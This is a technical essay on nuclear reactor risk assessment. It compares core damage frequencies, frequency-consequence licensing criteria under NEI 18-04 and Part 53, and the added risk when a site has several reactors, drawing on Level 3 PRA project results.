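|---|---|---|---|
| Figures as published | 64.7 | 0.71 | 91 |
| Internal events at power, Circa-2012 | 57.5 | 0.46 | 125 |
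| Internal events at power, 2020-FLEX | 23.5 | 0.46 | 51 |
| All operating modes, no earthquakes, Circa-2012 | 139 | 0.71 | 196 |
| All operating modes, no earthquakes, 2020-FLEX | 83 | 0.71 | 117 |

In these models the EPR is 50 to 200 times safer. It is plausible that the EPR is safer, because it has four emergency diesels and two more of a different design for blackouts, while the reference plant has two emergency diesels per reactor. The size of the advantage is much less certain. The last two rows don't cover exactly the same hazards either, since the reference plant's total includes high winds and the EPR's only external hazard is losing its source of cooling water, for instance when debris blocks the intake.

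Adding earthquakes could matter more than all the other corrections. The reference plant's core damage frequency from earthquakes was 10.8 per million reactor-critical-years. If the EPR's were a tenth of that, it would exceed the EPR's entire published total, which leaves earthquakes out. AREVA and EDF assessed how much shaking the design could withstand, but did not convert the result into a frequency. They expected the total to stay below their objective of 10 per million once they added earthquakes. Assuming the same one-tenth figure, the total would be about 1.8 per million, which meets that objective.

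Release frequencies vary more widely. Using the 100 TBq threshold, AREVA and EDF calculated 0.077 large releases per million reactor-years, of which 0.041 were early. The reference plant's published Circa-2012 figures are about 570 times as high for large releases but only 23 times as high for large early releases. Much of the gap comes from late containment failure, which is common in the NRC's seven-day model.

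Neither CDF includes the spent fuel pool. AREVA and EDF put the frequency of fuel damage in the EPR's pool at 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ per reactor-year, less than half a percent of the CDF. But when they multiplied the frequency of each cesium release by its size, pool accidents accounted for 86 percent of the total. Comparing core damage frequencies would leave out nearly all of the pool's contribution.

US plants are easier to compare, but their CDFs still vary widely. Siu and colleagues collected recent estimates for 61 reactors, covering both internal and external hazards. Total CDFs ranged from 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, with a median of 5 × 10⁻⁵. Owners had produced most of these estimates to support requests for license changes. The NRC's guideline for many of those changes is a total below 10⁻⁴, so owners of plants with higher totals had less reason to apply, and the sample may be skewed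 somewhat toward lower CDFs.

### Reactors without a core damage state

The definitions of core damage assume solid fuel in metal tubes under water. Coated-particle fuel has no such tubes. Manufacturers seal each grain of uranium, less than a millimeter across, in layers of carbon and silicon carbide, and press thousands of the grains into a graphite ball or block. Helium cools a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor, so there is no water level that could fall.

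A few particle coatings are defective from the start, and more fail as the fuel gets hotter, particularly above about 1,600 °C. Damage therefore increases gradually, with no natural point at which the core becomes damaged. An analyst could define core damage as the failure of, say, 1 in 1,000 particles, but the resulting frequency would depend on that threshold and would have no clear relation to a CDF for a water-cooled reactor.

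The problem is now practical. In the *Final Safety Evaluation Related to the Long Mott Energy, LLC, Construction Permit* (2026), the NRC staff recommended that the Commission make the findings needed for a permit to build four Xe-100 reactors in Texas. The Xe-100 is a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor that uses coated fuel particles.

In many molten-salt designs, the fuel is dissolved in the salt that carries the heat, so the nearest equivalent to core damage might be a leak from the vessel. But some fission products bubble out of the salt and collect in a separate gas system, and operators may drain the salt or process it elsewhere, so a large share of the radioactive material can be outside the core before any accident begins. Other molten-salt designs use coated particles as fuel and the salt only as a coolant.

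A limit on the release itself is easier to apply across reactor designs. Each Xe-100 produces about 200 megawatts of heat, so by simple scaling from the reference plant it would contain roughly 2 × 10¹⁶ becquerels of cesium-137. A release of 100 TBq would be about half a percent of that, compared with 0.025 percent at the reference plant. The analyst still has to estimate how much gets out, but 100 TBq contaminates the same area of land whichever reactor it came from. Regulators can also set limits on frequency and dose together, without defining an intermediate state of the fuel such as core damage.

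### What the accident record can check

After Fukushima, several researchers estimated core damage frequency by dividing the number of accidents by the years reactors had operated. Siu and colleagues compare these estimates, which depend heavily on what each researcher counted.

| Accidents counted worldwide | Number | Reactor-years | Rate per 10,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fuel melting at reactors that ever supplied a grid | 11 | 14,400 | 8 |
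| Fermi 1, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three at Fukushima | 6 | 15,400 | 4 |
| Chernobyl and three at Fukushima | 4 | 14,500 | 3 |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima as one | 3 | – | 2 |

Fermi 1 was an early American reactor cooled by liquid sodium, and part of its fuel melted in 1966. For boiling water reactors with containments like Fukushima's, the count is 3 in 1,900 reactor-years, or about 16 per 10,000. The world's reactors have run for roughly 6,000 more reactor-years since these estimates were made, which would lower the rate in the second row from 4 to about 3.

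Even the lowest rate in the table is four times the US median from PRA. Siu and colleagues reply that dividing accidents by reactor-years treats all reactors as interchangeable. Designs, sites and regulators differ, and owners changed their plants after each accident. Calculated CDFs for US boiling water reactors alone differ by a factor of 20. The NRC used this argument when a member of the public objected to the CDF in the license renewal for the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio.

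The reply is a good reason not to assign the world average to a particular plant, but it doesn't show that the PRA values are right. If analysts set aside every past accident because owners have since fixed its causes, the accident record can never provide evidence against the models.

A fairer test is to add up the calculated frequencies for a whole fleet and compare the expected number of accidents with the actual number. The plants don't have to be alike for this to work. US owners' studies from the mid-1990s implied about 1 core damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years. Siu and colleagues count one accident, Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years of US operation. At the calculated rate, the expected number of accidents over that many reactor-years is 0.38 and the chance of at least one is 32 percent, so the US record is consistent with the models.

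The worldwide accident record is harder to reconcile with PRA estimates. Counting Fukushima once and leaving out Fermi 1, there were three accidents in about 15,400 reactor-years. If the worldwide average had been 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, the chance of three or more would be about 20 percent. At the current US median, it would be about 4 percent. Many of those reactors were older or had weaker safety systems than today's US plants, so this is only mild evidence that PRAs understate the risk. Siu and colleagues accept that a large gap between the estimates and the record should prompt analysts to re-examine their methods.

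One large early release, at Chernobyl, in 15,200 reactor-years gives a rate of about 7 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, against a median of 3 × 10⁻⁶ in US owners' studies. Chernobyl had no containment of the kind US plants have, so this comparison is weak evidence about US plants.

The record is more useful for testing parts of the models. Pumps and diesels fail often enough for their failure rates to be measured, and NRC studies found that observed failure rates generally agreed with the values in NUREG-1150 and the owners' PRAs. The observed reliability of four of five types of safety system was also reasonably consistent with the models, but there was too little data to judge the fifth. Early PRAs used expert judgment to estimate the frequencies of some initiating events, and those estimates turned out to be too high. These checks cannot reveal an accident that the model leaves out. A serious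 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975 led analysts to develop detailed fire models, which the *Reactor Safety Study* had lacked.

### Scoring near misses

The NRC also learns from events that stopped short of core damage. It started the Accident Sequence Precursor program in 1979, following advice from Harold Lewis's review group. For each event, analysts calculate the conditional core damage probability (CCDP), the chance that the event would have led to core damage given what actually failed. They set the probability of each observed failure to 1 and leave the rest of the PRA model unchanged, so equipment that worked keeps its normal failure probability, since it might have failed.

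Take the two-diesel plant from the earlier example, where each diesel fails 3 percent of the time, 5 percent of failures are shared, and the chance of not restoring power in time is 0.1. If the plant loses offsite power and both diesels start, the CCDP is

0.0023 × 0.1 = 2.3 × 10⁻⁴

If diesel A fails, the chance that B fails too is 0.0023 / 0.03, or about 8 percent, because the two failures may share a cause. The CCDP then rises to about 8 × 10⁻³.

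Some faults are found before the equipment is needed. Suppose diesel A was broken for 30 days without anyone noticing, for a reason that could not affect B. During that time the plant's core damage frequency was 9 × 10⁻⁵ per year instead of 7 × 10⁻⁶. The added probability of core damage is the difference multiplied by 30/365, or about 7 × 10⁻⁶. The NRC generally treats an event or fault as a precursor if its score is at least 10⁻⁶, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 10⁻³.

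Analysts can add up the scores to estimate how close a fleet has come to an accident. A hundred events with a CCDP of 1 in 1,000 would count as a tenth of an accident. One of the post-Fukushima estimates was based on both precursor scores and actual accidents. It put the core damage frequency of US reactors at inland sites at about 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, twice the median from owners' PRAs.

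Precursor scores use far more of the operating record than a count of meltdowns does, but they aren't an independent test of PRA, because they combine actual failures with a PRA model's estimate of the chance that the remaining defenses would also have failed. At Davis-Besse in 2002, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin stainless lining to hold the pressure. The NRC scored the plant's condition at 6 in 1,000. Standard PRA models did not include that kind of corrosion, so analysts had to estimate separately how likely the lining was to burst.

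## Would a frequency-consequence curve do better than a single number?

Core damage frequency counts an accident the same whether the radioactive material stays inside the containment or contaminates a county. A frequency-consequence (F-C) diagram distinguishes the two cases by plotting how often each accident happens against how much harm it does. A regulator draws a line across the diagram and treats accidents below it as acceptable.

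### Farmer's line

F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority proposed such a line in *Siting Criteria – A New Approach* (1967). Regulators at the time divided accidents into credible ones, which a plant had to withstand, and incredible ones, which designers could ignore. Farmer saw no logical place to put that boundary. He suggested estimating each accident's frequency and iodine-131 release, in curies, and plotting the two on logarithmic scales. Iodine-131 collects in the thyroid and was the main worry after the 1957 fire at Windscale in England, which released roughly 20,000 curies of it.

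Over most of its length, Farmer's line has a slope of −1.5:

highest acceptable frequency = k / release^1.5

where k sets how strict the line is. A release ten times larger has to be about 32 times rarer. With a slope of −1 it would only have to be ten times rarer, and every accident on the line would release the same number of curies per year on average. Under Farmer's line, that average falls by a factor of about three for each tenfold increase in the size of the release.

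The steeper slope reflects an aversion to large accidents, at least where harm is proportional to the amount released, as it roughly is for cancers under the no-threshold model. Early deaths rise much faster than dose, so a slope of −1.5 might not even keep the expected number of them constant. Farmer also flattened the line for small releases, so that a plant couldn't have one every few years.

### Separate points or a running total

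Farmer's test treats each accident separately. An exceedance curve instead shows the total frequency of all accidents with at least a given consequence. The charts in the 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* are exceedance curves. The NRC concluded from them that other kinds of accidents and disasters were about 10,000 times more likely than reactors to kill large numbers of people.

The difference matters when a plant has many accident sequences. This example uses a line with Farmer's slope that allows a release of 1,000 curies 100 times per million years, and a hypothetical plant with four sequences. Frequencies are per million years.

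| Release (curies) | Limit | Frequency of this sequence | Frequency of releases at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 60 | 103.5 |
| 2,000 | 35.4 | 30 | 43.5 |
| 4,000 | 12.5 | 11 | 13.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Every sequence passes, but the running total exceeds the limit at three of the four sizes. An analyst can also make a failing sequence pass by dividing it. A sequence that released 4,000 curies 20 times per million years would fail, but it would pass if the analyst split it into two sequences of 10 each, according to which pump broke first. The exceedance curve would be the same either way.

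The area under an exceedance curve equals the average consequence per year, here 0.189 curies. This average summarizes the curve in a single number, but it no longer reflects any special aversion to large accidents. The Netherlands limits the combined frequency of all accidents at or above a given size. Accidents that kill ten or more people must be rarer than 1 in 100,000 per year, and those that kill 100 or more must be rarer than 1 in 10 million per year, which gives the limit a slope of −2 on a log-log plot.

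Both kinds of plot are uncertain in frequency and in consequence. The 1975 study put the uncertainty in its early-death estimates at about a factor of five in frequency and four in the number of deaths. On a line with a slope of −1.5, underestimating the consequence by a factor of four is as serious an error as underestimating the frequency by a factor of eight.

### The American version for advanced reactors

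The Licensing Modernization Project, led by the utility Southern Company and partly funded by the US Department of Energy, turned the F-C diagram into a licensing method for reactors not cooled by ordinary water. The Nuclear Energy Institute published the method in 2019 as NEI 18-04, and the NRC endorsed it in Regulatory Guide 1.233 in June 2020.

Designers use a PRA to find event sequences and group those with similar causes, plant responses and releases into families. For each family, they calculate a frequency per plant-year and the dose a person would receive over 30 days at the exclusion area boundary, the edge of the land the owner controls around the reactor. The family's frequency determines its event category and dose target.

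| Frequency per plant-year | Category | Dose target | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 10 | Anticipated operational occurrence | Frequency × dose below 0.1 rem per year | Annual dose limit for the public |
| 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | Anticipated operational occurrence | 1 rem | Federal guideline for sheltering or evacuation |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 | Design basis event | Rises from 1 to 25 rem | NRC dose criterion for siting a reactor |
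| 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10 million | Beyond design basis event | Rises from 25 to 750 rem | Health objective for early death |

The last point on the line follows from the early death objective of 5 in 10 million per year. On the illustrative dose curve used earlier for early deaths, 750 rem kills almost everyone, so a person who stayed at the boundary would have a yearly risk of death from that one event about equal to the objective. The target's designers pieced it together from existing rules, but its average slope from 1 rem to 750 rem is −1.5, the same as Farmer's.

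*The Impact of External Hazards and FLEX Credit* (Humberstone, Compton and colleagues, 2022) points out that those rules measure dose in different ways. The evacuation guideline uses a four-day dose that includes material on the ground, while the siting criterion uses a two-hour dose that excludes it. Health objective calculations usually assume that people evacuate. The target uses a 30-day dose, which is normally larger than a two-hour or four-day dose from the same release, so in this respect it is stricter than the rules it is based on.

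Because the target applies to each family separately, the method adds three checks on the total from all events:

- Doses above 0.1 rem at the boundary must occur less than once per plant-year.
- The average risk of early death within a mile must meet the NRC's health objective.
- The average risk of fatal cancer within 10 miles must meet the other health objective.

These checks leave a gap in the middle of the diagram. Suppose a plant has ten event families, each giving 25 rem at the boundary with a frequency of 9 in 100,000 per year. Each family meets its target, but together they cause a 25-rem accident about once in 1,100 years, nine times as often as the line allows for a single family. A dose of 25 rem causes no early deaths. If the average person within 10 miles received 1 rem, the added cancer risk would be about 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ per year, less than a quarter of the objective, so the plant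 would pass every check.

Designers also use the diagram to decide which equipment needs the strictest quality controls. Suppose a leak happens 5 times in 1,000 plant-years, and the dose is 0.5 rem if a cooling system works and 40 rem if it fails. The system fails once in 1,000 demands, so the 40-rem accident happens 5 times in a million plant-years. The target at that frequency is about 170 rem, so the accident meets it, and the 0.5-rem outcome also meets its target.

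To see whether the plant depends on the cooling system, the designer assumes that the system never works. The 40-rem accident then happens 5 times in 1,000 years, and the target at that frequency is only 1.6 rem. The designer must therefore classify at least one system that can provide the cooling as safety-related. The diagram also shows how reliable that system must be. A 40-rem accident is acceptable up to about 5 times in 100,000 years, so the system may fail in no more than about 1 in 100 demands.

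Equipment that isn't safety-related still gets special treatment if it matters enough to risk, for instance by contributing more than 1 percent of one of the cumulative limits, or if the plant needs it for defense in depth. The rest can be of ordinary commercial quality. Finally, designers show, with cautious assumptions, that the dose from design-basis accidents stays below 25 rem even if only the safety-related equipment works.

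### A trial on the reference plant

The method was meant for new designs, but Humberstone and colleagues tried it on an operating reactor using results from the Level 3 PRA project. They plotted the 16 release categories against the target, first for internal events and floods alone. The five categories with the highest doses accounted for over 90 percent of the summed dose but only about 1 percent of the accident frequency. The six with the lowest doses accounted for less than 0.5 percent of the dose and about 75 percent of the frequency.

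The team then added fires, earthquakes and high winds, and gave credit for FLEX. Eight categories became more frequent, two became less frequent and six stayed the same. The doses didn't change because the team kept the same source terms. Together these changes raise the plant's core damage frequency, but that single figure doesn't show that FLEX outweighed the added hazards in two categories.

Humberstone and colleagues report no category above the target and conclude that the plant's safety profile is "broadly consistent" with the goals for advanced reactors. They recommend giving most attention to the categories nearest the line but don't say which those are. They calculated doses for people who do not evacuate, which makes the result more convincing. But they didn't calculate the uncertainty in frequency or dose, which the full method requires.

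The published frequencies for internal events and floods give some idea of what the target requires for each type of accident. The next table treats a reactor-critical-year as a plant-year and each type of failure as one point.

| Containment failure | Circa-2012 frequency per million | Dose target (rem) | 2020-FLEX frequency per million | Dose target (rem) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow overpressure | 33.0 | 51 | 12.5 | 95 |
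| Late burn or detonation | 12.1 | 97 | 6.5 | 145 |
| Tubes rupture after core damage | 0.60 | 670 | 0.24 | None |
| Interfacing-system break | 0.34 | None | 0.34 | None |

The target line stops at a frequency of 0.5 per million, so it doesn't cover interfacing-system breaks, although they cause most of the plant's early death risk. The full method is stricter than this table. It drops an event from the comparison only if the upper end of the event's frequency range is below the cutoff, and analysts still examine rarer events for sudden jumps in consequence. Even so, the diagram has no target for the rare, severe accidents it should be best at revealing.

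### Grouping, and the lack of a total

Whether interfacing-system breaks have a target also depends on how analysts group them. NEI 18-04 counts frequencies for the whole plant, and the reference site has two reactors, so the frequency doubles from 0.34 to 0.68 per million, which is above the cutoff. But if analysts plot scrubbed and unscrubbed releases separately, the frequencies are about 0.46 and 0.20, both below the cutoff.

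The effect is much larger at the extremes. Humberstone reports in *Licensing Modernization Project for Operating Reactors* that the 16 release categories summarize about 50,000 cut sets. If analysts plotted every cut set separately, the average frequency would be around 1.4 per billion years, and almost nothing would appear on the diagram. NEI 18-04 rules this out by requiring analysts to group similar sequences into families, but people can disagree about what counts as similar. The trial probably erred on the strict side, since its release categories combine accidents with different causes, such as blackouts and pipe breaks, that a designer would normally separate.

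Core damage frequency also depends on modeling choices, but not on how the analyst groups accidents, because it adds up the frequencies of all accidents that damage the core. That makes it easier to use for routine decisions, such as whether an owner may change a plant. On an F-C diagram, one change might move several points by different amounts. The owner could report the smallest remaining margin, but that would ignore every other accident. Adding up frequency times dose would include them all, but a decrease in frequent small releases could then offset an increase in rare large ones, which the diagram was supposed to prevent.

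The method also takes more work, because its two health checks require census data and an evacuation model. A dose at a fixed boundary requires neither, so it is simpler to calculate than deaths in a population. Even with the extra work, the method doesn't cover everything that matters. A 30-day dose at the fence gives little information about how much land would be contaminated or how many people would lose their homes.

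For a water-cooled plant that already has a Level 1 PRA, these are good reasons to use core damage frequency every day and look at a frequency-consequence diagram occasionally. The NRC's *LMP for Operating Reactors* similarly describes the method as a source of extra insight for operating plants, but not as a way to license new water-cooled ones.

The case for the diagram is much stronger for a reactor with no clear core damage state. Accidents at a gas-cooled or molten-salt reactor still have a frequency and a dose, so a leak from a gas-processing tank can appear on the same diagram as an accident in the core. The method has now been through a full construction review. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Issues First High-Temperature Gas-Cooled Reactor Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years* (2026), the NRC approved construction of the four Xe-100 reactors at Long Mott in November, after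 its first review of a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor under this framework. The company needs a separate license before it can load fuel.

### What Part 53 requires

In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write licensing rules that would work for any type of reactor. The staff planned to base the new rules, 10 CFR Part 53, on the Licensing Modernization Project. NEI 18-04 is guidance, so applicants can propose something else. The staff's drafts, from 2020 onward, went further and would have made meeting the health objectives a legal requirement for the first time.

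White, whose organization had lobbied for a different approach, objected that this would in effect force every applicant to produce a detailed PRA, even where a simpler analysis could show that a reactor was safe. When the Commission rejected the requirement in 2024, Commissioner Wright proposed letting applicants choose their own measure, whether the health objectives, core damage frequency, a release frequency or something new.

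The final rule, Part 53, follows that idea. It took effect on April 29, 2026, well ahead of the 2027 deadline, according to the NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026). Applicants can still use the older rules instead. Part 53 keeps a fixed criterion of 25 rem for design-basis accidents. For other licensing-basis events, eCFR's *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* contains no numbers and requires the applicant's analysis to include "comprehensive risk metrics" that meet objectives "acceptable to" the NRC and provide "an appropriate level of safety".

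Applicants must also set their own criteria for judging each event or category of events. Under eCFR's *Design and Analysis Requirements*, they can use a PRA, another systematic evaluation of risk, or a combination, and must update it at least every five years. They sort equipment into three classes much like those in NEI 18-04.

One commenter on the draft feared that such a vague requirement would make it harder to ensure that new reactors are as safe as existing ones. Another thought it unrealistic to expect a company to invent a risk measure and get it approved within a single application, when the NRC had needed years to develop its own. Industry groups wanted the requirement moved into guidance. In its replies, the NRC (2026) kept it in the rule as a "foundational element" but said that "no single regulatory requirement governs whether a plant is 'safe enough.'" The agency said that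 the health objectives would be an acceptable choice, and that core damage frequency could be another for reactors where it is meaningful.

In August 2026 the NRC asked for comments by September 21 on draft guidance that would give more specific advice about acceptable measures (*Draft Regulatory Guide*, 2026). It has also amended Part 53. A rule completed in October lets applicants cite an earlier authorization by the Department of Energy or the Department of War as evidence that a design works.

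The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53*, an analysis by a group that favors nuclear power, predicts that most applicants will use established benchmarks to avoid trouble. That seems likely, since a company gains little by being the first to defend a new measure. If so, the health objectives could become the standard in practice, even though the Commission left them out of the rule. If companies do choose their own measures, one might report a core damage frequency and another a set of points on an F-C diagram, and a reader would have no direct way to tell which plant was safer.

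## How does the risk change when a site has several reactors?

The tsunami of March 11, 2011 struck Fukushima Daiichi, a site with six reactors. The three that were running all melted down within four days, and problems at each one hampered work on the others. On March 12, crews had just connected a power truck to unit 2 when unit 1's building exploded and the debris damaged the cable. On March 14, the explosion at unit 3 wrecked fire engines and hoses that crews had laid out for unit 2, whose only working cooling pump failed the same day. A single emergency center directed the work on all six reactors, and its staff also feared that unit 4's spent fuel pool was boiling dry. Sharing a site helped unit 5, because crews could run cables to it from a diesel generator at unit 6 that had survived the flood. Both reactors escaped damage.

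A PRA of one reactor leaves out most of the ways reactors on a site affect each other, because its analysts usually assume that the site's crews, pumps and water are free to serve that reactor. Its results also don't show whether accidents would happen separately or together, since each reactor's core damage frequency can be the same either way. Suppose three reactors each have a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year. If their accidents are always separate, the site has an accident about every 3,300 years on average, and each damages one core. If the same floods cause all of them, the site has an accident every 10,000 years on average, and each damages three cores.

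An early exception was the 1983 PRA of the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, which considered accidents at two reactors, though the owners never built the second. Interest in PRAs of several reactors revived after Fukushima. According to Cooper and Kuritzky, two American engineering societies were still writing a standard for them in July 2026.

### How trouble at one reactor can reach another

The Level 3 project's staff searched the reference site for links between its two reactors, using categories adapted from guidance by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and EPRI.

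| Type of link | Examples at the reference site |
|---|---|
| Events that strike both reactors | Loss of offsite power, loss of service cooling water, earthquakes, high winds, some fires |
| Shared supplies and systems | Switchyards, an alternate power source, water and portable pumps for severe accidents |
| Identical components | Diesels, breakers, valves, and the steam-driven pump at each reactor |
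| Operators and organization | The same training and procedures, one technical support center |
| Accidents that spread | Fires that cross from one reactor's equipment to the other's |
| Correlated earthquake damage | Similar equipment that breaks in the same shaking |

The staff judged the reactors "loosely coupled" except in earthquakes and certain fires. Each has its own safety systems, and few operator errors at one would make errors at the other more likely. A shared procedure could mislead both crews, but according to EPRI's guidance, shared training and procedures should help more often than they hurt.

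Sharing equipment can also lower or raise the risk. Crews could in principle connect one reactor's diesel generator to the other reactor. Cooper, Sancaktar and colleagues (2025) report in the project's *Volume 8* that the analysts considered including this option in the risk estimate, but learned that the plant had no formal procedure for it and that a botched connection could leave both reactors without power.

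### Calculating the overlap

The NRC's software could not handle a complete model of both reactors. The staff instead started from the cut sets they already had for one reactor and estimated how often the same failures would also damage the other core. For each initiating event, they reviewed the cut sets that made up about 95 percent of the core damage frequency, then scaled up the result. Added together, these estimates give the multi-unit core damage frequency (MUCDF), the frequency of accidents that damage both cores at about the same time. For cut set i,

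MUCDFᵢ = CDFᵢ × r × (c + p − cp)

Here CDFᵢ is the cut set's frequency at one reactor, and r is the fraction of its initiating events that affect both reactors. The coupling factor c is the chance that a failure at the first reactor also occurs at the second because of a shared cause. The term p is the average chance of core damage at one reactor after the initiating event, and it accounts for unrelated failures at the second reactor. Subtracting cp avoids double-counting cases where shared-cause and unrelated failures both occur.

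In the leading cut set for weather-related loss of offsite power, the breakers that should disconnect the dead line all jam from a common cause. This happens 1.37 × 10⁻⁶ times per year at one reactor. About 62.5 percent of these power losses strike both reactors, the staff set c at 0.2, and p is 0.0023. The frequency for both cores is therefore

1.37 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.625 × (0.2 + 0.0023 − 0.0005) = 1.73 × 10⁻⁷ per year

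In the next cut set, a reactor's two diesels break down for unrelated reasons and nobody restores power in time. At a single reactor, this cut set is 63 percent as frequent as the first. With no shared cause, c is zero, and the frequency of damage to both cores is 1.2 × 10⁻⁹, less than 1 percent of the figure for the first cut set.

The result depends heavily on c, but there are few data for estimating it. The staff chose 0.2 for most common-cause failures and 1.0 for certain parts of the service cooling water system, such as its pumps. A value of 1.0 means that whenever all six of one reactor's pumps fail from a single cause, the other reactor's six fail too. The staff call both values conservative.

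According to Cooper, Sancaktar and colleagues' summary, the IAEA's guidance treats earthquake damage as fully correlated when the equipment is essentially identical, in the same building, on the same level and facing the same way. The staff assumed full correlation for earthquakes more broadly than the guidance does, and assumed no correlation for high winds.

### Accidents that damage both cores

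The multi-unit core damage frequency (MUCDF) for the Circa-2012 plant is 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-critical-year, or about once in 77,000 reactor-critical-years. The table compares it with the core damage frequency of one reactor, with both given per million reactor-critical-years.

| Cause | One reactor | Both reactors | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of offsite power | 39.6 | 1.8 | 5% |
| Loss of service cooling water | 8.8 | 3.2 | 37% |
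| Other internal events and floods | 16.3 | 0 | 0% |
| Fires | 61.4 | 0.3 | 0.5% |
| Earthquakes | 10.8 | 6.9 | 63% |
| High winds | 13.8 | 0.8 | 6% |
| All hazards at power | 151 | 13.0 | 9% |

Earthquakes cause 53 percent of the double accidents but only 7 percent of core damage at a single reactor. Fires are the reverse. They are one of the two largest risks to each reactor but rarely reach both. Loss of service cooling water contributes 25 percent of the MUCDF, largely because of the assumption about the pumps. If such a loss spread to the second reactor only one time in five, the MUCDF would be about a fifth lower. (Cooper, Sancaktar and colleagues print an overlap of 0.6 percent for winds, but their own frequencies give about 6 percent.)

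The overlap for earthquakes rises steeply with the strength of the shaking, given here as a multiple of the acceleration of gravity.

| Peak shaking | One reactor | Both reactors | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 1.30 | 0.08 | 6% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 1.22 | 0.12 | 10% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 1.62 | 0.82 | 51% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 2.43 | 1.85 | 76% |
| 0.9 to 1.1 | 2.24 | 2.02 | 90% |
| 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.72 | 98% |
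| Above 1.5 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 100% |

In weak earthquakes, a second reactor's core is usually damaged only if a common-cause failure also affects its equipment, whereas in strong earthquakes the shaking itself breaks the same things at both reactors.

To find how often at least one core on the site is damaged, analysts add the two reactors' frequencies and subtract the overlap, which the sum counts twice:

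site CDF = CDF₁ + CDF₂ − MUCDF

Cooper, Sancaktar and colleagues give a frequency of 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ per year for a single reactor, so the site's frequency with both reactors running is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ per year, or once in 4,200 years. That is probably too low, because the single-reactor figure includes only events that can strike both reactors. With the full 1.51 × 10⁻⁴ from the table, the site's frequency is 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ per year, or once in about 3,500 years.

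FLEX and the new pump seals halve the multi-unit core damage frequency (MUCDF) to 6.5 × 10⁻⁶ and lower the site's core damage frequency to about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. Double accidents from loss of service cooling water fall by 94 percent, but double accidents from the strongest earthquakes hardly change. Earthquakes then cause almost 90 percent of the remaining double accidents.

### Do loosely coupled reactors add little?

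Cooper, Sancaktar and colleagues conclude that accidents involving both reactors are not a major contributor to risk at the reference site. Their numbers support this, since fewer than one in 20 core damage accidents on the site would involve both cores. The second reactor still nearly doubles the chance of an accident somewhere on the site, because the two reactors are loosely coupled and their accidents mostly happen separately.

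The small overlap also depends on leaving out much of what went wrong at Fukushima. The staff screened out external floods, which may be reasonable for this site but removes the hazard that disabled Fukushima. Their model of double releases assumes that the accident at one reactor doesn't affect how the accident at the other unfolds, which rules out events such as an explosion at one reactor destroying the other's hoses. It also assumes that having two accidents at once doesn't make the emergency response worse.

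Assuming that failures at the two reactors are fully correlated in earthquakes probably makes the MUCDF too high, and assuming that they are uncorrelated in winds may make it too low. If every wind accident damaged both cores, the MUCDF would double.

### When both reactors release radioactive material

Each reactor's accident can end in any of 16 release categories, which gives 136 possible pairs for two reactors. NRC staff estimated the frequencies of only a few pairs, and only for accidents started by weather-related loss of offsite power or by earthquakes with shaking between 1.1 and 1.5 times gravity. The notice announcing the draft report, NRC's *Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project Documentation (Volume 8)* (2025), attributes the limit to "computational challenges". The number of combinations grows rapidly as reactors are added, to 3,876 for four reactors and more than 17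 million for twelve.

After a power loss, the two containments fail almost independently. In the earthquake, the same shaking stops both from sealing. If these failures were independent, both containments would be unsealed about 0.07 times per million years. In the staff's model, this happens 0.28 times per million years, and almost no accidents leave only one containment unsealed.

The harm from two releases at once can be more or less than the harm from two separate accidents.

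| What happens at both reactors | Measure | Both at once | Sum of two separate accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow overpressure | Fatal cancers per 10,000 people within 10 miles | 7.9 | 12.2 |
| Slow overpressure | Cost within 50 miles | $2.1 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Tubes rupture after core damage | Early deaths per million people nearby | 4.1 | 0.11 |
| Tubes rupture after core damage | Cost within 50 miles | $14.0 billion | $16.8 billion |

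When a second reactor also releases radioactive material, cancer risk less than doubles, probably because relocation limits each person's dose. Early deaths much more than double because the second release can push doses over the threshold for fatal radiation sickness. For the smaller release, costs more than double, presumably because a second one leaves more land too contaminated for people to return to. A single large release already contaminates much of that land too heavily for people to return.

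Double accidents don't increase the site's large early release frequency (LERF) in this study, because no plausible pair of smaller releases is both large and early enough to count. Two slow overpressure releases together reach the threshold for a large release after 57 hours, instead of 66 for one alone. The staff warn that the LERF result may not hold for plants with many reactors, where several minor releases could add up to a serious one.

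### Adding the spent fuel pools

The site's two spent fuel pools are connected, so water can flow between them. The next table compares their yearly risk from all hazards with that of one reactor at power in the Circa-2012 case.

| Measure | One reactor | Both pools | Pools relative to reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release frequency | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.4% |
| Individual cancer risk within 10 miles | 6.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1% |
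| Total dose within 50 miles (person-rem) | 27 | 0.52 | 2% |
| Cost within 50 miles | $230,000 | $8,400 | 4% |

An average pool release costs about $14 billion and an average reactor release about $1.4 billion, so the ratio of pool risk to reactor risk is about ten times higher when risk is measured by cost rather than by release frequency.

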